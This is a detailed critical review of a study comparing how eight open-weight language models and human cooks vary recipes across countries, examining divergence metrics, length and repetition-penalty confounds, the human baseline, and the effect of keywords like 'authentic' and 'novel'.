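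This fits the averages, but a falling rate doesn't prove that the models' scores are flat, because the rate also falls if a model's divergence rises by a smaller percentage than the human cooks' does. The study also compares domestic and foreign recipes more directly. The researchers fed human and generated recipes back into the models, converted the models' internal states at five stages of processing into distributions over words, and measured how much more the foreign recipes diverged than the domestic ones. In the later stages, this difference was much smaller for the models' recipes than for the human ones on Difference, New Surprise and Divergent Surprise. The models' foreign versions seem to stand out less from their domestic versions than human ones do.

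Some of this flatness arises because scores are already near the top of the scale. If a Qwen recipe for Moroccan couscous scores 0.997 on Difference, a Japanese version can hardly score higher. New Surprise leaves only slightly more room, since the Qwen models average 0.97 on it. No model averages above 0.55 on Uniqueness or Divergent Surprise, so flat scores on those metrics are better evidence that a model adapts its recipes too little to a change of country.

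Newness is the exception, with about the same gap for domestic and foreign recipes. Carichon and colleagues see this as one reason why it is the only metric on which the models' scores relate to cultural distance as human scores do. But human Newness hardly changes with distance, so there was little increase in the human scores to close the gap.

### Divergence and cultural distance

The researchers correlated each metric with the four cultural distances, separately for the human recipes and for each model. Each range in the table runs from the lowest to the highest of the metric's four correlations. The human figures come from the earlier study by Carichon and colleagues.

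| Metric | Human correlations | Models compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Newness | −0.069 to 0.001 | Similar or slightly stronger in most models |
| Uniqueness | 0.090 to 0.166 | Substantially weaker |
| Divergent Surprise | 0.057 to 0.147 | Weaker, and negative for Orion and Falcon |
| Difference | 0.098 to 0.167 | Negative, except in the Gemma models, where it is negligible |
| New Surprise | 0.158 to 0.274 | Negative in all eight |

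The models' success on Newness counts for little, since a model can match the human recipes there by showing almost no relationship.

The reversal on New Surprise is more serious. As the country becomes more distant, human versions of a recipe tend to contain more word combinations that the references lack, but the models' versions tend to contain fewer. If couscous followed the overall pattern, a model's Japanese version would use slightly more conventional word pairs than its Algerian one.

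Carichon and colleagues stress that the models fail on the two metrics with the strongest human correlations, New Surprise and Difference. New Surprise does belong in that pair, but Difference is practically tied with Uniqueness in the human data (0.167 against 0.166 for religion, for example), and Uniqueness is slightly ahead for values. The models keep a weak version of the human pattern on Uniqueness, so the paper's abstract goes a little too far in saying that their divergence does not correlate with cultural distance.

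The ceiling is a plausible explanation for the reversals in the Qwen models and Phi-4. When nearly all of a model's scores lie between 0.95 and 1, the correlation depends on small differences, which may reflect the dish or the length of the text more than the country. The ceiling explains the reversal less well for Gemma 2, which writes mostly coherent recipes and averages 0.75 on New Surprise. Its scores had room to rise with distance, but they fell. Falcon had even more room and shows the same reversal, although its poor output makes it a weaker example.

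The two datasets also weight countries differently. The number of human recipes per country in GlobalFusion depends on what the websites provided, with Mexico, Italy, Greece, the United States and Germany best represented, whereas the models wrote the same number for every country. A country with only three human versions of a dish therefore has little influence on the human correlation but as much as any other country on the model correlation. Carichon and colleagues don't mention correcting for this. This difference seems unlikely to reverse the sign in eight models, but it could shift correlations this small in either direction. Using one average per dish and country in both datasets would remove the imbalance.

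As with the human recipes, statistical significance is little help here, because the samples are again huge and a model's answers to several dozen near-identical prompts about the same dish and country are far from independent. The stronger evidence is that the sign on New Surprise is the same in every model, including models from different developers.

### Size, languages and newer versions

Bigger, newer and multilingual models did no better at matching the human pattern. Carichon and colleagues attribute the differences they found between models mainly to how well each one follows instructions. The evidence is stronger for some of these comparisons than for others.

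The study includes two successive models from each of two families, and in neither family did the newer model write recipes closer to human ones. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 have almost identical scores. Gemma 3 diverges more than Gemma 2 on every metric except Newness, with Difference rising from 0.76 to 0.95.

The evidence on model size is weaker. Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), showed no stronger correlations than models less than half as large. But those models come from other developers and learned from different data, and the study doesn't include two sizes of the same model. These differences could hide a benefit of size.

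Multilingual models had no advantage over Gemma 2 and Llama 3, which the paper describes as English-only. But all the prompts and recipes were in English, which the researchers acknowledge may have held the multilingual models back. A model trained on Japanese cooking sites may draw on them more readily when prompted in Japanese.

The paper attributes the poor output of Orion and Falcon to a lack of instruction tuning. But the researchers tested Orion-14B-Chat, which the paper elsewhere describes as a conversational model, and developers make such models by training them further to respond to users. Only Falcon is clearly untuned, so the study has only one clear example of a model without this training. Orion also produced about an eighth as many valid recipes as the better models. The paper's regional breakdown of ingredients has no Orion figures for South America or Oceania, which suggests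 that Orion produced few or no usable recipes for those regions. Its correlations may therefore be based on a different set of countries from the other models'.

### Would newer models do better?

All eight models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and all are well behind the best models of late 2026. Falcon-40B dates from 2023, and the newest, the Qwen3 model, came out in July 2025. The study includes no closed models, which many people use for writing and can reach only through the developer's service.

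As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with newer or closed models. The results therefore describe one generation of open-weight models, and it is unknown whether current models still diverge too much or still ignore cultural distance. Several recipe studies from the second half of 2026 examine closely related questions.

*Recipes for Creativity* (Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand, 2026) gives some support to the idea that generated recipes are unusual by human standards. It used Meta models to invent entries for the Pillsbury Bake-Off, an American cooking contest, by repeatedly generating recipes and keeping the best. The results tended to combine stranger flavours than the human entries. One recipe put prosciutto, a yuzu and tomato sauce and matcha cream on crescent rolls. Four AI judges gave the generated recipes from one experiment average creativity scores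 of 3.84 to 3.93 out of 5, compared with 3.64 for 30 human entries. But they rated the winning human recipe more original than the generated ones, and one of the judges was the model that had written the recipes. The contest also rewards novelty, so the results may not apply to a simple request for a Moroccan couscous.

Another study found that a somewhat newer model still wrote recipes that were too alike. Farmer (2026), in *Concept-Guided Prompting Strategies Increase Diversity in LLM-Generated Recipe Populations*, asked gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for a recipe 1,000 times, changing only a meaningless code in the prompt. The average embedding distance between two of these recipes was 0.335, compared with 0.671 between two of 168 human recipes from one website. The model could choose any dish, so the study tests how varied its recipes are when no dish is specified. A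 model that repeats a few dishes under those conditions might still adapt a named dish well.

Newer models also seem to be poor at telling regional cuisines apart. In *CulturalMenuBench* (2026), a test that combines pictures and text about food, leading models answered 94 to 97 per cent of standard multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 38 to 56 per cent when choosing a dish's sub-region from four options, where guessing would score 25 per cent. All the recipes in the test come from one Chinese website, so the foreign dishes are Chinese adaptations. Recognising where a dish comes from is also a different skill from writing a version of it, though a model that can't do the first will probably be unreliable at the second.

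*FlavourBench* (2026) covers more models (27) and comes closer to cooking. Each task asks the model to choose three ingredients out of eight, and some tasks concern regional cuisines. The score depends on agreement with a fixed computer model of how 1,790 ingredients relate, which the paper distinguishes from universal human taste. A high score would show that a model can choose ingredients that suit a region by that standard, but not whether it changes a dish as much as human cooks do, or changes it more for Japan than for Algeria.

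## How much of the extra divergence could come from length, wording and the choice of baseline?

A model's couscous recipe might diverge more than a human cook's because it is for a different dish, or because it describes a similar dish at greater length and in less common words. The five metrics compare only the words of the instructions, so they can't separate these explanations. Carichon and colleagues don't test the alternatives, but the tables in their two papers are detailed enough for some rough checks.

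### Do longer recipes score higher?

The models' average recipes range from 61 words or word fragments for Falcon-40B to 425 for Qwen3. Among the six models that followed the prompt well, Uniqueness (the JSD between a recipe and the pooled references) rises almost in step with length. These are the scores for prompts with the keyword "novel":

| Model | Average length | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
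| Gemma 2 | 114 | 0.385 |
| Llama 3 | 199 | 0.469 |
| Gemma 3 | 274 | 0.474 |
| Phi-4 | 303 | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5 | 393 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3 | 425 | 0.541 |

Across six models, the two columns correlate at 0.92. Carichon and colleagues don't report this figure, and it is weak evidence because there are only six models and they also differ in training. The two weaker models fit the pattern less well, and including them lowers the correlation to 0.82. Orion's recipes, for example, average only 66 words or fragments, yet it scores 0.483, slightly more than Gemma 3.

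However, longer texts do not generally score higher. In their study of human recipes, Carichon and colleagues found a correlation of −0.524 between Uniqueness and length, so longer recipes tend to be closer to the pooled references. A model that wrote exactly like human cooks but at greater length should therefore score lower on Uniqueness than they do.

The next table extends the comparison to the other metrics. The human column comes from the same study, and the model column is calculated from the six models' averages. Correlations between averages are usually stronger than those between single recipes, so only the signs are comparable.

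| Metric | Correlation with length, human recipes | Correlation with average length, six models |
|---|---|---|
| Newness | −0.09 | −0.77 |
| Uniqueness | −0.52 | 0.92 |
| Difference | −0.02 | 0.81 |
| New Surprise | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| Divergent Surprise | 0.56 | 0.89 |

Greater length could explain part of the models' excess on the two Surprise metrics, because the signs agree. For Uniqueness the signs are opposite, and for Difference the length of the human texts hardly matters. The Newness formula divides by the length of the text, which lowers the scores of wordy models. The four models with the shortest recipes have the four highest Newness scores, ranked from shortest to longest.

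Carichon and colleagues report that the average human reference recipe has 544 tokens before they drop words such as "the" and 69 afterwards, but the 544 looks like a count of characters. One Moroccan couscous recipe that they print in full has about 470 characters and 90 words, roughly 50 of which would remain after filtering. If the same share remains in the average human recipe, the 69 tokens correspond to about 120 words before filtering, close to Gemma 2's average of 114.

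Gemma 2 still diverges more than the human cooks on all five metrics. Its average Newness of 0.025 is about five times the highest plausible human average. If the two papers count length in comparable ways, Gemma 2's extra divergence has little to do with length. The Qwen models write more than three times as much as a human cook, so their scores are harder to interpret.

### What length does to the formula

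Shorter human recipes score higher on Uniqueness because they are smaller samples. Suppose the references use 100 words equally often, and a cook uses only those words. A recipe that uses 25 of them once each has a JSD of 0.55 from the references, with both sides weighted equally. The JSD falls to 0.31 with 50 of the words and to 0 with all 100. None of these recipes contains a word that is missing from the references, so the shorter ones diverge more only because they leave out more of the 100 words.

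Two samples from a single distribution can appear to diverge even though the true divergence is 0. Statisticians call this finite-sample bias. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (2015) examines this case and, for word frequencies, relates the bias to the number of different words divided by the length of the text. That ratio is higher in a recipe, where many words occur only once or twice, than in a novel.

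Shade and Altmann (2023), in *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts*, worked out the bias for texts of unequal length. The bias shrinks as both texts grow and also depends on the ratio between their lengths. In tests on books from Project Gutenberg, an online library, they found that the JSD was robust to unequal lengths. That may not hold for a recipe with 69 content words, which is a far smaller sample.

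Length should also lower Difference, which compares a recipe with each reference separately. If two cooks each pick 50 of the 100 words at random, their recipes will share about 25 and be 0.5 apart. A recipe with all 100 words is only 0.31 from either one. A long recipe made of the usual words should therefore be closer to the references than they are to each other, but most of the models' recipes are farther away. Their extra words must largely be ones that human cooks seldom use for the dish.

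All of this assumes equal weights. In *Generalized Word Shift Graphs*, Gallagher, Frank and colleagues (2020) describe two common choices, equal weights and weights proportional to the number of words in each text. Proportional weights reverse the effect of length. With 61 references, the maximum would rise from about 0.12 bits for a recipe of average length to 0.33 bits for one four times as long.

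Like the models' average scores, two correlations in Carichon and colleagues' human data suggest that they used equal weights. With proportional weights, Uniqueness should tend to rise with the length of the recipe, but it falls. It should also drop sharply as the number of references grows, but the correlation is slightly positive, at 0.14 or 0.17 (the table seems to have two columns swapped). The papers link to code on GitHub that could confirm which weights were used.

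### Filler words

The extra words may explain the high scores even if they have nothing to do with food. For example, a model could keep the Moroccan couscous from the earlier worked example unchanged but give half the text to words that the references lack, such as "fragrant", "gently" and "ensure".

| Word | Reference (P) | Wordy version (Q) | Mixture (M) | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
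| semolina | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.025 |
| onion | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.018 |
| lamb | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.012 |
| cinnamon | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.006 |
| filler words | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |

The wordy version has a JSD of 0.31, and swapping the lamb and cinnamon for chicken and allspice gave 0.30. A change in writing style can therefore raise the JSD as much as a change in ingredients, even though a diner would notice only the ingredients.

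Filler also makes real adaptation harder to detect. Suppose the model writes a Jamaican version with chicken and allspice and keeps the same filler. Its score rises by 0.21, from 0.31 to 0.52. Without filler, the same change of dish would raise the score by 0.30, from 0 to 0.30. Filler therefore raises the average divergence and shrinks the gap between domestic and foreign versions by about a third. These are the two main faults that Carichon and colleagues find in the models, and in this example filler causes both.

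Padding that stays the same for every country can't explain why New Surprise falls with cultural distance in all eight models, but differences in length between countries might. New Surprise is lower in shorter texts, so it would tend to fall with distance if models write shorter instructions for cuisines they have less information about. Carichon and colleagues report the models' recipe lengths by model but not by country. In the human data, foreign versions are only slightly longer, averaging 72 content words compared with 69 for domestic ones.

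### A penalty on repeating words

The repetition penalty of 1.4 may have pushed the models towards unusual words. At each step a model scores every possible next token, and here it always picked the highest-scoring one. In vLLM, the software Carichon and colleagues used, the penalty divides a positive score by 1.4 if the token has already appeared in the prompt or the output. Suppose "lamb" scores 20 and "meat" scores 15. The model writes "lamb" the first time, but after that "lamb" drops to 14.3, so the model writes "meat" instead.

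Recipes normally repeat words. The 90-word Moroccan recipe, for example, mentions lamb five times. This penalty makes a model more likely to write "meat", "pieces" or "protein" instead, and each substitute moves its word counts further from the references. The effect grows as the text gets longer and more words are penalised, which fits the rise in Uniqueness with length across the six models.

The prompt asks for a list of ingredients and then for instructions that use only those ingredients. By the time the model starts on the instructions, it has already written the name of every ingredient once, so the penalty discourages the words that the prompt requires. This may partly explain why the models so often listed ingredients and then failed to use them properly. The penalty also applies to the name of the dish from the start, because the name is in the prompt.

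The penalty also weakens one of the paper's checks on quality. Carichon and colleagues take the low number of immediately repeated words as a sign that the recipes were mostly sound, but a penalty on repetition would lower that number anyway. The penalty applied only to the models' recipes, and the size of its effect is unknown because the paper reports no run without it.

### Whose recipes are the human baseline?

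The human variations have another advantage over the models' recipes because they come from the same collection as the references. Both share the habits of English-language cooking websites, such as how they phrase a step, how much they explain and how they end a recipe. A model's recipe for Moroccan couscous could be faithful and still diverge more than a held-back human one because it doesn't share those habits.

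The country labels don't make up for this, since a "Jamaican" couscous need not be by a Jamaican cook. Of the two couscous recipes that Carichon and colleagues print, the Jamaican one uses the American words "skillet" and "cilantro". The Moroccan one calls for lamb seasoned with "Moroccan spice", a name that nobody in Morocco would need, and capitalises "Baby Peas" like a product name. Both recipes read as if someone wrote them for shoppers abroad, though these details don't prove where the writers live.

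The human scores therefore show how contributors to English-language websites change a dish when they give it a national label. Some of those contributors will come from that country, but the dataset doesn't identify them. The upward slope with cultural distance may partly reflect how English-speaking home cooks imagine foreign food, or which ingredients they can buy. A model that described what people in Kingston cook could score worse against this baseline than one that copied an American idea of Jamaican food.

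Carichon and colleagues acknowledge that the websites introduce linguistic and cultural bias. They prefer recipes to films partly because the writer states a recipe's country, whereas a film's director, actors and themes may point to different countries. That is a fair reason for choosing recipes, but the stated country is the dish's and not necessarily the writer's.

The baseline still has some merit. The models wrote in English in response to English prompts, and many people who make such requests would otherwise have looked for a recipe on one of these websites. The models also learned from large amounts of web text, so they could have used the websites' style. The comparison can show that the models depart from what English-language readers are used to, but not that they misrepresent Jamaican cooking.

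Unlike flaws in the cultural distances, the shared house style favours only the human side of the comparison. It is a bigger problem for the claim that models diverge too much than for the claim that their divergence ignores cultural distance, because an offset that is the same for every country raises all of a model's scores without changing their order.

### When a similarity score measures length

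Other research on homogenisation has also confused text length with content. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) rechecked an earlier study by Liu of two political forums on Reddit. The earlier study had found that conservatives' comments became more alike after late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, while liberals' comments changed much less. It measured similarity as the average cosine similarity between embeddings. Cosine similarity is close to 1 when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction.

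To isolate length, Liu and Shu cut each of 20,000 comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. The topics and authors stayed the same, but the average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. That increase is eight times the change the earlier study reported for conservatives. The result depends on the encoder, the model that turns text into embeddings. These figures are for DeBERTa, which isn't trained to judge similarity. The rise was even larger with BGE, which is trained for that purpose, but similarity stayed nearly flat with a third encoder, mpnet.

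Liu and Shu then ran a placebo test. They replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, from any group and any month, which preserved only the lengths. The placebo data reproduced 81 per cent of the difference between conservatives and liberals. The conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then levelled off, and the end of that decline had looked like a new trend in the original analysis. When Liu and Shu compared only comments of similar length, the difference disappeared under all three encoders.

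On two technical sites in Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, answers instead grew longer after ChatGPT's release. They also seemed to become more alike, but similarity rose even more in the placebo.

Length doesn't explain every finding of this kind. Liu and Shu also reanalysed 293 short stories from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which some writers received an idea from a language model. Stories by writers who received one AI idea were more alike under all three encoders. They were also longer, but under DeBERTa a smaller effect remained after controlling for length (p = 0.06).

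The recipe metrics use word counts, so the flaws of a particular encoder don't affect them. They are still sensitive to length, and a placebo test would work for them too. Farmer's finding that generated recipes are more alike than human ones is based on embedding distances, so the lengths of the recipes in the two sets could affect it.

### The same wording or the same idea?

Recipe metrics based on words may also count a change in wording as a change in the dish. Researchers can study the two separately in computer code, because programmers can solve a problem the same way with different variable names. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) analysed 61,565 programs that people submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, where competitors work on the same data problem.

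Burtch measured wording and approach separately. The wording measure (TF-IDF) compares short sequences of code and gives more weight to distinctive ones. The approach measure uses embeddings made for searching code. To check both measures, Burtch built test programs that combined five methods with five ways of naming variables. The embeddings placed programs with the same method closer together, while the wording measure grouped programs by how their variables were named.

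After the release of ChatGPT, the programs in each contest grew more alike in wording, but Burtch found no significant change in approach. The clearest convergence was in the "seed", an arbitrary number that programs often use to make random steps repeatable. Many programmers already used 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The share of seeded programs that used 42 rose from about 42 per cent when ChatGPT came out to 91.9 per cent in May 2026. Variable names and code for loading data also converged, while calls to machine-learning algorithms did not.

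The result for approach is less certain than the result for wording. The estimated monthly change in embedding distance was −0.0007, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.0021 to 0.0006. That interval includes −0.0017, the change Burtch found for wording. In a separate analysis, contests with more AI-written code also had slightly more similar approaches, though the link was about half as strong as for wording. Kaggle rewards competitors who find something better than the rest, which may keep their methods different.

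In Burtch's explanation, people choose the algorithm themselves and leave the details to the assistant, so only the details converge. Someone who asks for a Jamaican version of couscous, by contrast, chooses only the dish and the country and leaves nearly everything else to the model, including the cooking method and the seasoning. By the same reasoning, the substance of the recipe could converge as well as the phrasing, but word counts alone can't establish whether it does.

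### Tests that would separate the causes

The easiest test is to regenerate a sample of the recipes with the repetition penalty off. If Uniqueness fell towards the human level, the penalty would be responsible for much of the excess.

Controlling for length requires comparing texts of similar size. Liu and Shu divide their comments into five length groups, measure similarity within each and average the results. For recipes, researchers could also draw the same number of content words at random from every text, say 50, and repeat the draw many times. Cutting long recipes off after 50 words would be worse, because it would remove the later steps. Such controls can matter a good deal. When Carichon and colleagues controlled for lexical diversity in the human recipes, the direct link between Uniqueness and three of the four cultural distances nearly doubled. They report no equivalent adjustment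 in their comparison of humans with models.

To test the effect of style, a model could rewrite human recipes in its own style while keeping every ingredient, quantity and step. Suppose the originals average 0.40 on Uniqueness, the rewritten versions 0.50 and the model's own recipes 0.54. Style would then account for 0.10 of the 0.14 excess. Someone would have to check that the rewriting did not change the dish, since a swapped ingredient would invalidate the test. A version of Burtch's check would complement this, using five different couscous recipes, each written in five styles. If the metrics placed different recipes in the same style closer together than the same recipe in different styles, a high score would be weak evidence of a difference in cooking.

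A simpler analysis needs no new recipes. Gallagher and colleagues recommend ranking words by how much each contributes to the JSD to find out what drives a difference between texts. If words such as "allspice" and "plantain" came top, that would support the view that the models change the dish too much, whereas words such as "ensure" and "fragrant" would suggest that the difference comes from wording.

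Researchers could also measure how far a model's texts diverge from other texts by the same model. Carichon and colleagues list as a limitation that they measured divergence only from human references. If the reference set contained the model's own Moroccan couscous recipes, its habitual phrases would appear on both sides and mostly cancel out. They would still lower the scores. If the same filler made up half of each text, the swap of meat and spice would score 0.15 instead of 0.30. The test would therefore be better for comparing countries than for comparing a model's scores with human ones.

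The baseline would still need fixing after these tests, and that requires recipes by people who cook in the country concerned. Jamaica would be a good place to start, because cooks there can write in English, so translation wouldn't add another style. For Algeria or Japan, researchers would have to translate the recipes or run the whole comparison in Arabic or Japanese.

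## Do recipes change when the prompt says authentic, traditional or creative?

Comparing a model with itself avoids several problems of comparing it with human cooks, because the model's style, the repetition penalty and the reference recipes stay the same when only one word of the prompt changes. Carichon and colleagues made this comparison with ten keywords. Asking for a "novel" recipe did not reliably produce one further from human recipes than asking for an "authentic" one. They conclude that models misunderstand creativity and tradition, but their data don't support a claim that strong.

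### Ten keywords and several phrasings

Three of the keywords relate to tradition: "authentic", "traditional" and "prototypical". The others relate to novelty: "novel", "unique", "new", "different", "surprising", "original" and "creative, desirable and useful", a phrase close to Boden's definition of creativity. The keyword comes before the nationality, as in "a novel Moroccan version of this recipe", and the name of the dish follows, but the prompt contains no recipe. It also leaves out the 167 Moroccan recipes in the reference set, so it doesn't specify what a "different" couscous should differ from.

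The researchers also varied the phrasing, because small changes to a prompt can affect a model's answer. Some prompts defined the keyword, and others opened by giving the model the role of an expert on a country. In the printed example of an expert prompt, only this opening mentions the country, and the request is just for a version of the dish with the given keyword. A model could reasonably treat the opening as background and write an ordinary couscous recipe.

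The 44 recipes per dish and country would fit eleven options (the ten keywords and no keyword) in four phrasings each. But Carichon and colleagues don't break the keyword results down by phrasing, so it is unclear whether a definition or an expert role made any keyword more effective. They also don't compare the keywords with a prompt that has none, so their results don't show whether "novel" raises a model's usual divergence or whether "authentic" lowers it.

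According to vLLM's *sampling params*, the repetition penalty also covers words in the prompt, so including a definition probably had the side effect of making its words less likely to appear in the recipe.

### Tradition words against novelty words

For the main comparison, Carichon and colleagues used only recipes from the dish's origin country, such as Moroccan versions of Moroccan couscous. They compared the average divergence for the three tradition words with the average for six of the novelty words, leaving out "original". They found no systematic increase with the novelty words, although one might expect those words to produce clearly higher scores. The gaps were either small or different from model to model.

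They then compared the novelty words with one another, including "original". Here are the scores of two models on three of the five metrics:

| Keyword | Gemma 2: Newness | Gemma 2: Uniqueness | Gemma 2: Difference | Qwen3: Newness | Qwen3: Uniqueness | Qwen3: Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| novel | 0.027 | 0.385 | 0.714 | 0.0079 | 0.541 | 0.997 |
| unique | 0.025 | 0.404 | 0.795 | 0.0075 | 0.541 | 0.997 |
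| new | 0.023 | 0.399 | 0.773 | 0.0071 | 0.548 | 0.998 |
| different | 0.024 | 0.406 | 0.794 | 0.0072 | 0.541 | 0.997 |
| surprising | 0.024 | 0.407 | 0.823 | 0.0073 | 0.532 | 0.996 |
| creative, desirable and useful | 0.024 | 0.398 | 0.772 | 0.0072 | 0.527 | 0.997 |
| original | 0.027 | 0.382 | 0.659 | 0.0084 | 0.539 | 0.997 |

These averages combine domestic and foreign versions. Each dish has versions from 19 countries on average, so about one recipe in 19 is domestic, and the table mostly reflects requests for foreign versions, such as "a novel Jamaican version" of couscous.

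The choice of model affects the scores much more than the choice of keyword. On Uniqueness, a typical model's score varies by 0.022 between its lowest-scoring and highest-scoring keywords, while the eight models' averages range from 0.40 to 0.54. Replacing one word in 45 in a text identical to the references would give it a Uniqueness of 0.022. On Divergent Surprise, a typical model's score varies by 0.016 between keywords, while the models' averages range from 0.34 to 0.55.

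The keywords also don't affect the metrics that share their names. "New" gives Gemma 2 its lowest Newness score. Across five metrics and eight models, the matching keyword gives the highest score in three of 40 cases ("surprising" counts as the match for both Surprise metrics). Picking keywords at random would give about six. The models weren't given the metrics' technical definitions, so a mismatch isn't an error on their part, but it does mean that these words give users little control over particular kinds of novelty.

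### Why "novel" and "original" stand out

In all eight models, "novel" and "original" give the two highest Newness scores. If the order of the keywords were random, a given pair would take the top two places in one model out of 21. The models wrote about the same dishes and probably learned from similar data, so their results aren't independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

The effect is small in absolute terms, though. In Gemma 3, Newness rises by almost half from the lowest-scoring keyword to the highest, but only from 0.0047 to 0.0069. At the recipes' length, that is less than one additional new word per recipe. The same calculation gives about one word or less for every other model, assuming the gap comes from words appearing rather than disappearing.

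Carichon and colleagues add that "novel" and "original" consistently give the lowest Uniqueness and Difference across all models, but their figures only partly support this. The two keywords have the two lowest Uniqueness scores in five of the eight models and the two lowest Difference scores in five, though not the same five.

A recipe can score high on Newness and low on Uniqueness because Newness counts only words that stand out individually, whereas Uniqueness adds up every change, however small. For example, a couscous recipe that stays close to the usual version but mentions yuzu several times could score this way. A version with dozens of slightly unusual words, each used once, could score low on Newness and high on Uniqueness. Carichon and colleagues suggest that the models respond to a request for novelty by inserting atypical words, which fits the yuzu example.

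They also suggest that this emphasis on new words inflates the scores for surprise and Difference. The keyword scores are evidence against this for Difference, since "original" has the highest or second-highest Newness in every model but the lowest Difference in six of them. The evidence is mixed for New Surprise, where "novel" gives one of the two highest scores in six models, counting ties, but "original" does so in only two.

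Shorter recipes could produce much the same pattern. A word that the references lack contributes 0.01 bits if it appears once in a 50-word recipe but only 0.0025 bits in a 200-word one, so it passes the Newness threshold more easily in the shorter recipe. The models with shorter recipes also tend to score lower on Uniqueness and Difference. If "novel" and "original" led to shorter recipes, that could explain the pattern without the models having a particular idea of novelty. Carichon and colleagues report recipe lengths by model but not by keyword.

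"Original" is also ambiguous, since an original couscous can be an inventive one or the first version. Consumers seem to mix these ideas too. *Development and Validation of the Perceived Authenticity Scale for Cheese Specialties* cites a study by Liao and Ma in which people with a strong need for authenticity associated it with originality, heritage and scarcity, among other things. A model that took "original" to mean the first version would be right to stay closer to the references. The ambiguity can't explain the scores for "novel", which doesn't have this second meaning.

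### A ceiling on Difference

Difference is the share of references beyond a threshold distance. Some models' scores were already close to the maximum of 1, so a novelty word could hardly have raised them. The table shows each model's lowest and highest score across the seven keywords.

| Model | Lowest Difference | Highest Difference | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.659 (original) | 0.823 (surprising) | 0.164 |
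| Falcon | 0.469 (original) | 0.562 (different) | 0.093 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.908 (original) | 0.972 (creative, desirable and useful) | 0.064 |
| Llama 3 | 0.947 (original) | 0.976 (creative, desirable and useful) | 0.029 |
| Orion | 0.936 (original) | 0.956 (unique) | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | 0.987 (original) | 0.991 (unique, surprising) | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.995 (five keywords) | 0.998 (creative, desirable and useful) | 0.003 |
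| Qwen3 | 0.996 (surprising) | 0.998 (new) | 0.002 |

Models that score further below the maximum generally vary more between keywords. Qwen3's lowest score is within 0.004 of the maximum, so no keyword could have raised it by more than that, and its tiny range is not evidence that keywords have no effect on it.

Gemma 2's scores had room to change, and their range isn't negligible. For a dish with 61 references, changing "original" to "surprising" in the prompt puts about ten more references beyond the threshold. Replacing Gemma 2 with Gemma 3 raises the average Difference by 0.19, so in this case changing one word in the prompt has nearly as much effect as using a new version of the model.

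Carichon and colleagues say the differences between keywords are not statistically significant, but they don't name the test they used. This claim is hard to reconcile with the figures for Gemma 2. Because scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5, a gap of 0.164 would be about five times its standard error even if each of the 500 dishes counted as a single observation. That is well above the usual threshold for significance.

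The ceiling is a weaker explanation for why "authentic" and "traditional" had little effect. A score of 0.997 can't rise much, but it could fall a long way, and "authentic" should have lowered it if the word brought the recipes near the references. The threshold could still hide a partial success. If it were 0.5, a recipe that "authentic" moved from 0.8 to 0.6 away from every reference would still score 1. Uniqueness has no such threshold, and no model comes near its maximum, so the lack of a consistent effect on that metric is better evidence that the keywords do little.

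Even on Uniqueness, however, a model's recipes can change without the score changing much. A model might write a recipe for couscous with lamb and prunes when the prompt includes "authentic" and one with mango and feta when it includes "novel", and both could score 0.54. Comparing the existing recipes directly would show whether this happened. The temperature was 0, so nearly all the difference between the two recipes would come from the keyword.

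### Do the models misunderstand the words?

Carichon and colleagues suggest that the effect is weak because the models don't understand the boundaries between cultures. Their evidence is the countries the models named in recipe titles, which were wrong 25 to 50 per cent of the time when the prompt gave no country and 15 to 40 per cent of the time when it gave one. For example, the models often replaced Taiwan or Japan with China, and Tunisia with Morocco.

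Errors of this kind matter to anyone who wants a Tunisian dish, but they are little evidence of how models respond to the keywords. A model could confuse Tunisia with Morocco and still keep a traditional couscous closer to the usual recipe than a novel one. The error rate may also be too high when the prompt doesn't name a country. The dataset lists both Italy and Mexico as origins of lasagne, so a model that is given only the name "lasagne" and answers with an Italian recipe would be marked wrong for the Mexican entry.

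The reading also assumes that a traditional recipe should diverge less from the references, and this depends on what "traditional" and "authentic" mean. Kovacs (2019) notes that researchers agree authenticity has to do with being genuine, real and true, but have no consensus beyond that. O'Connor, Carroll and Kovács (2017), in *Disambiguating authenticity*, tested four meanings of the word on food:

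| Meaning | What makes something authentic | Likely effect on a recipe's divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Type | It is true to its genre, like a steakhouse with leather booths and prime beef | Lower |
| Craft | The maker uses the appropriate techniques and ingredients | Could go either way |
| Moral | The maker's choices are sincere and follow from their values | Probably none |
| Idiosyncratic | It has a well-known historical quirk | Higher |

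The last column is an inference about recipes, which the study did not test. Craft could increase or decrease divergence from the reference recipes because they come from English-language websites. If most of them use instant couscous, a recipe that calls for steaming the grain several times over a broth will diverge more from them, even though many Moroccan cooks would consider it more authentic.

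Craft authenticity also seems to matter more to diners than type authenticity. O'Connor and colleagues had 182 people choose which of two words better expressed each meaning of authenticity, then used those choices to score about 1.27 million restaurant reviews from New York, Los Angeles and Dallas. In their more reliable analyses, each extra point for craft was associated with 0.28 to 0.59 more stars, compared with 0.06 to 0.11 for type. The recipe metrics are best suited to detecting type authenticity.

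"Traditional" has a similar range of meanings. *Beyond Compliance*, a paper on food quality, cites consumer studies in which people associate the word with locality, familiarity, production methods and being passed down through generations, as well as old recipes. The paper also lists variable raw materials and limited standardisation among the features that give traditional foods their value. A village version of a dish can therefore be traditional and still be far from the average of 167 recipes.

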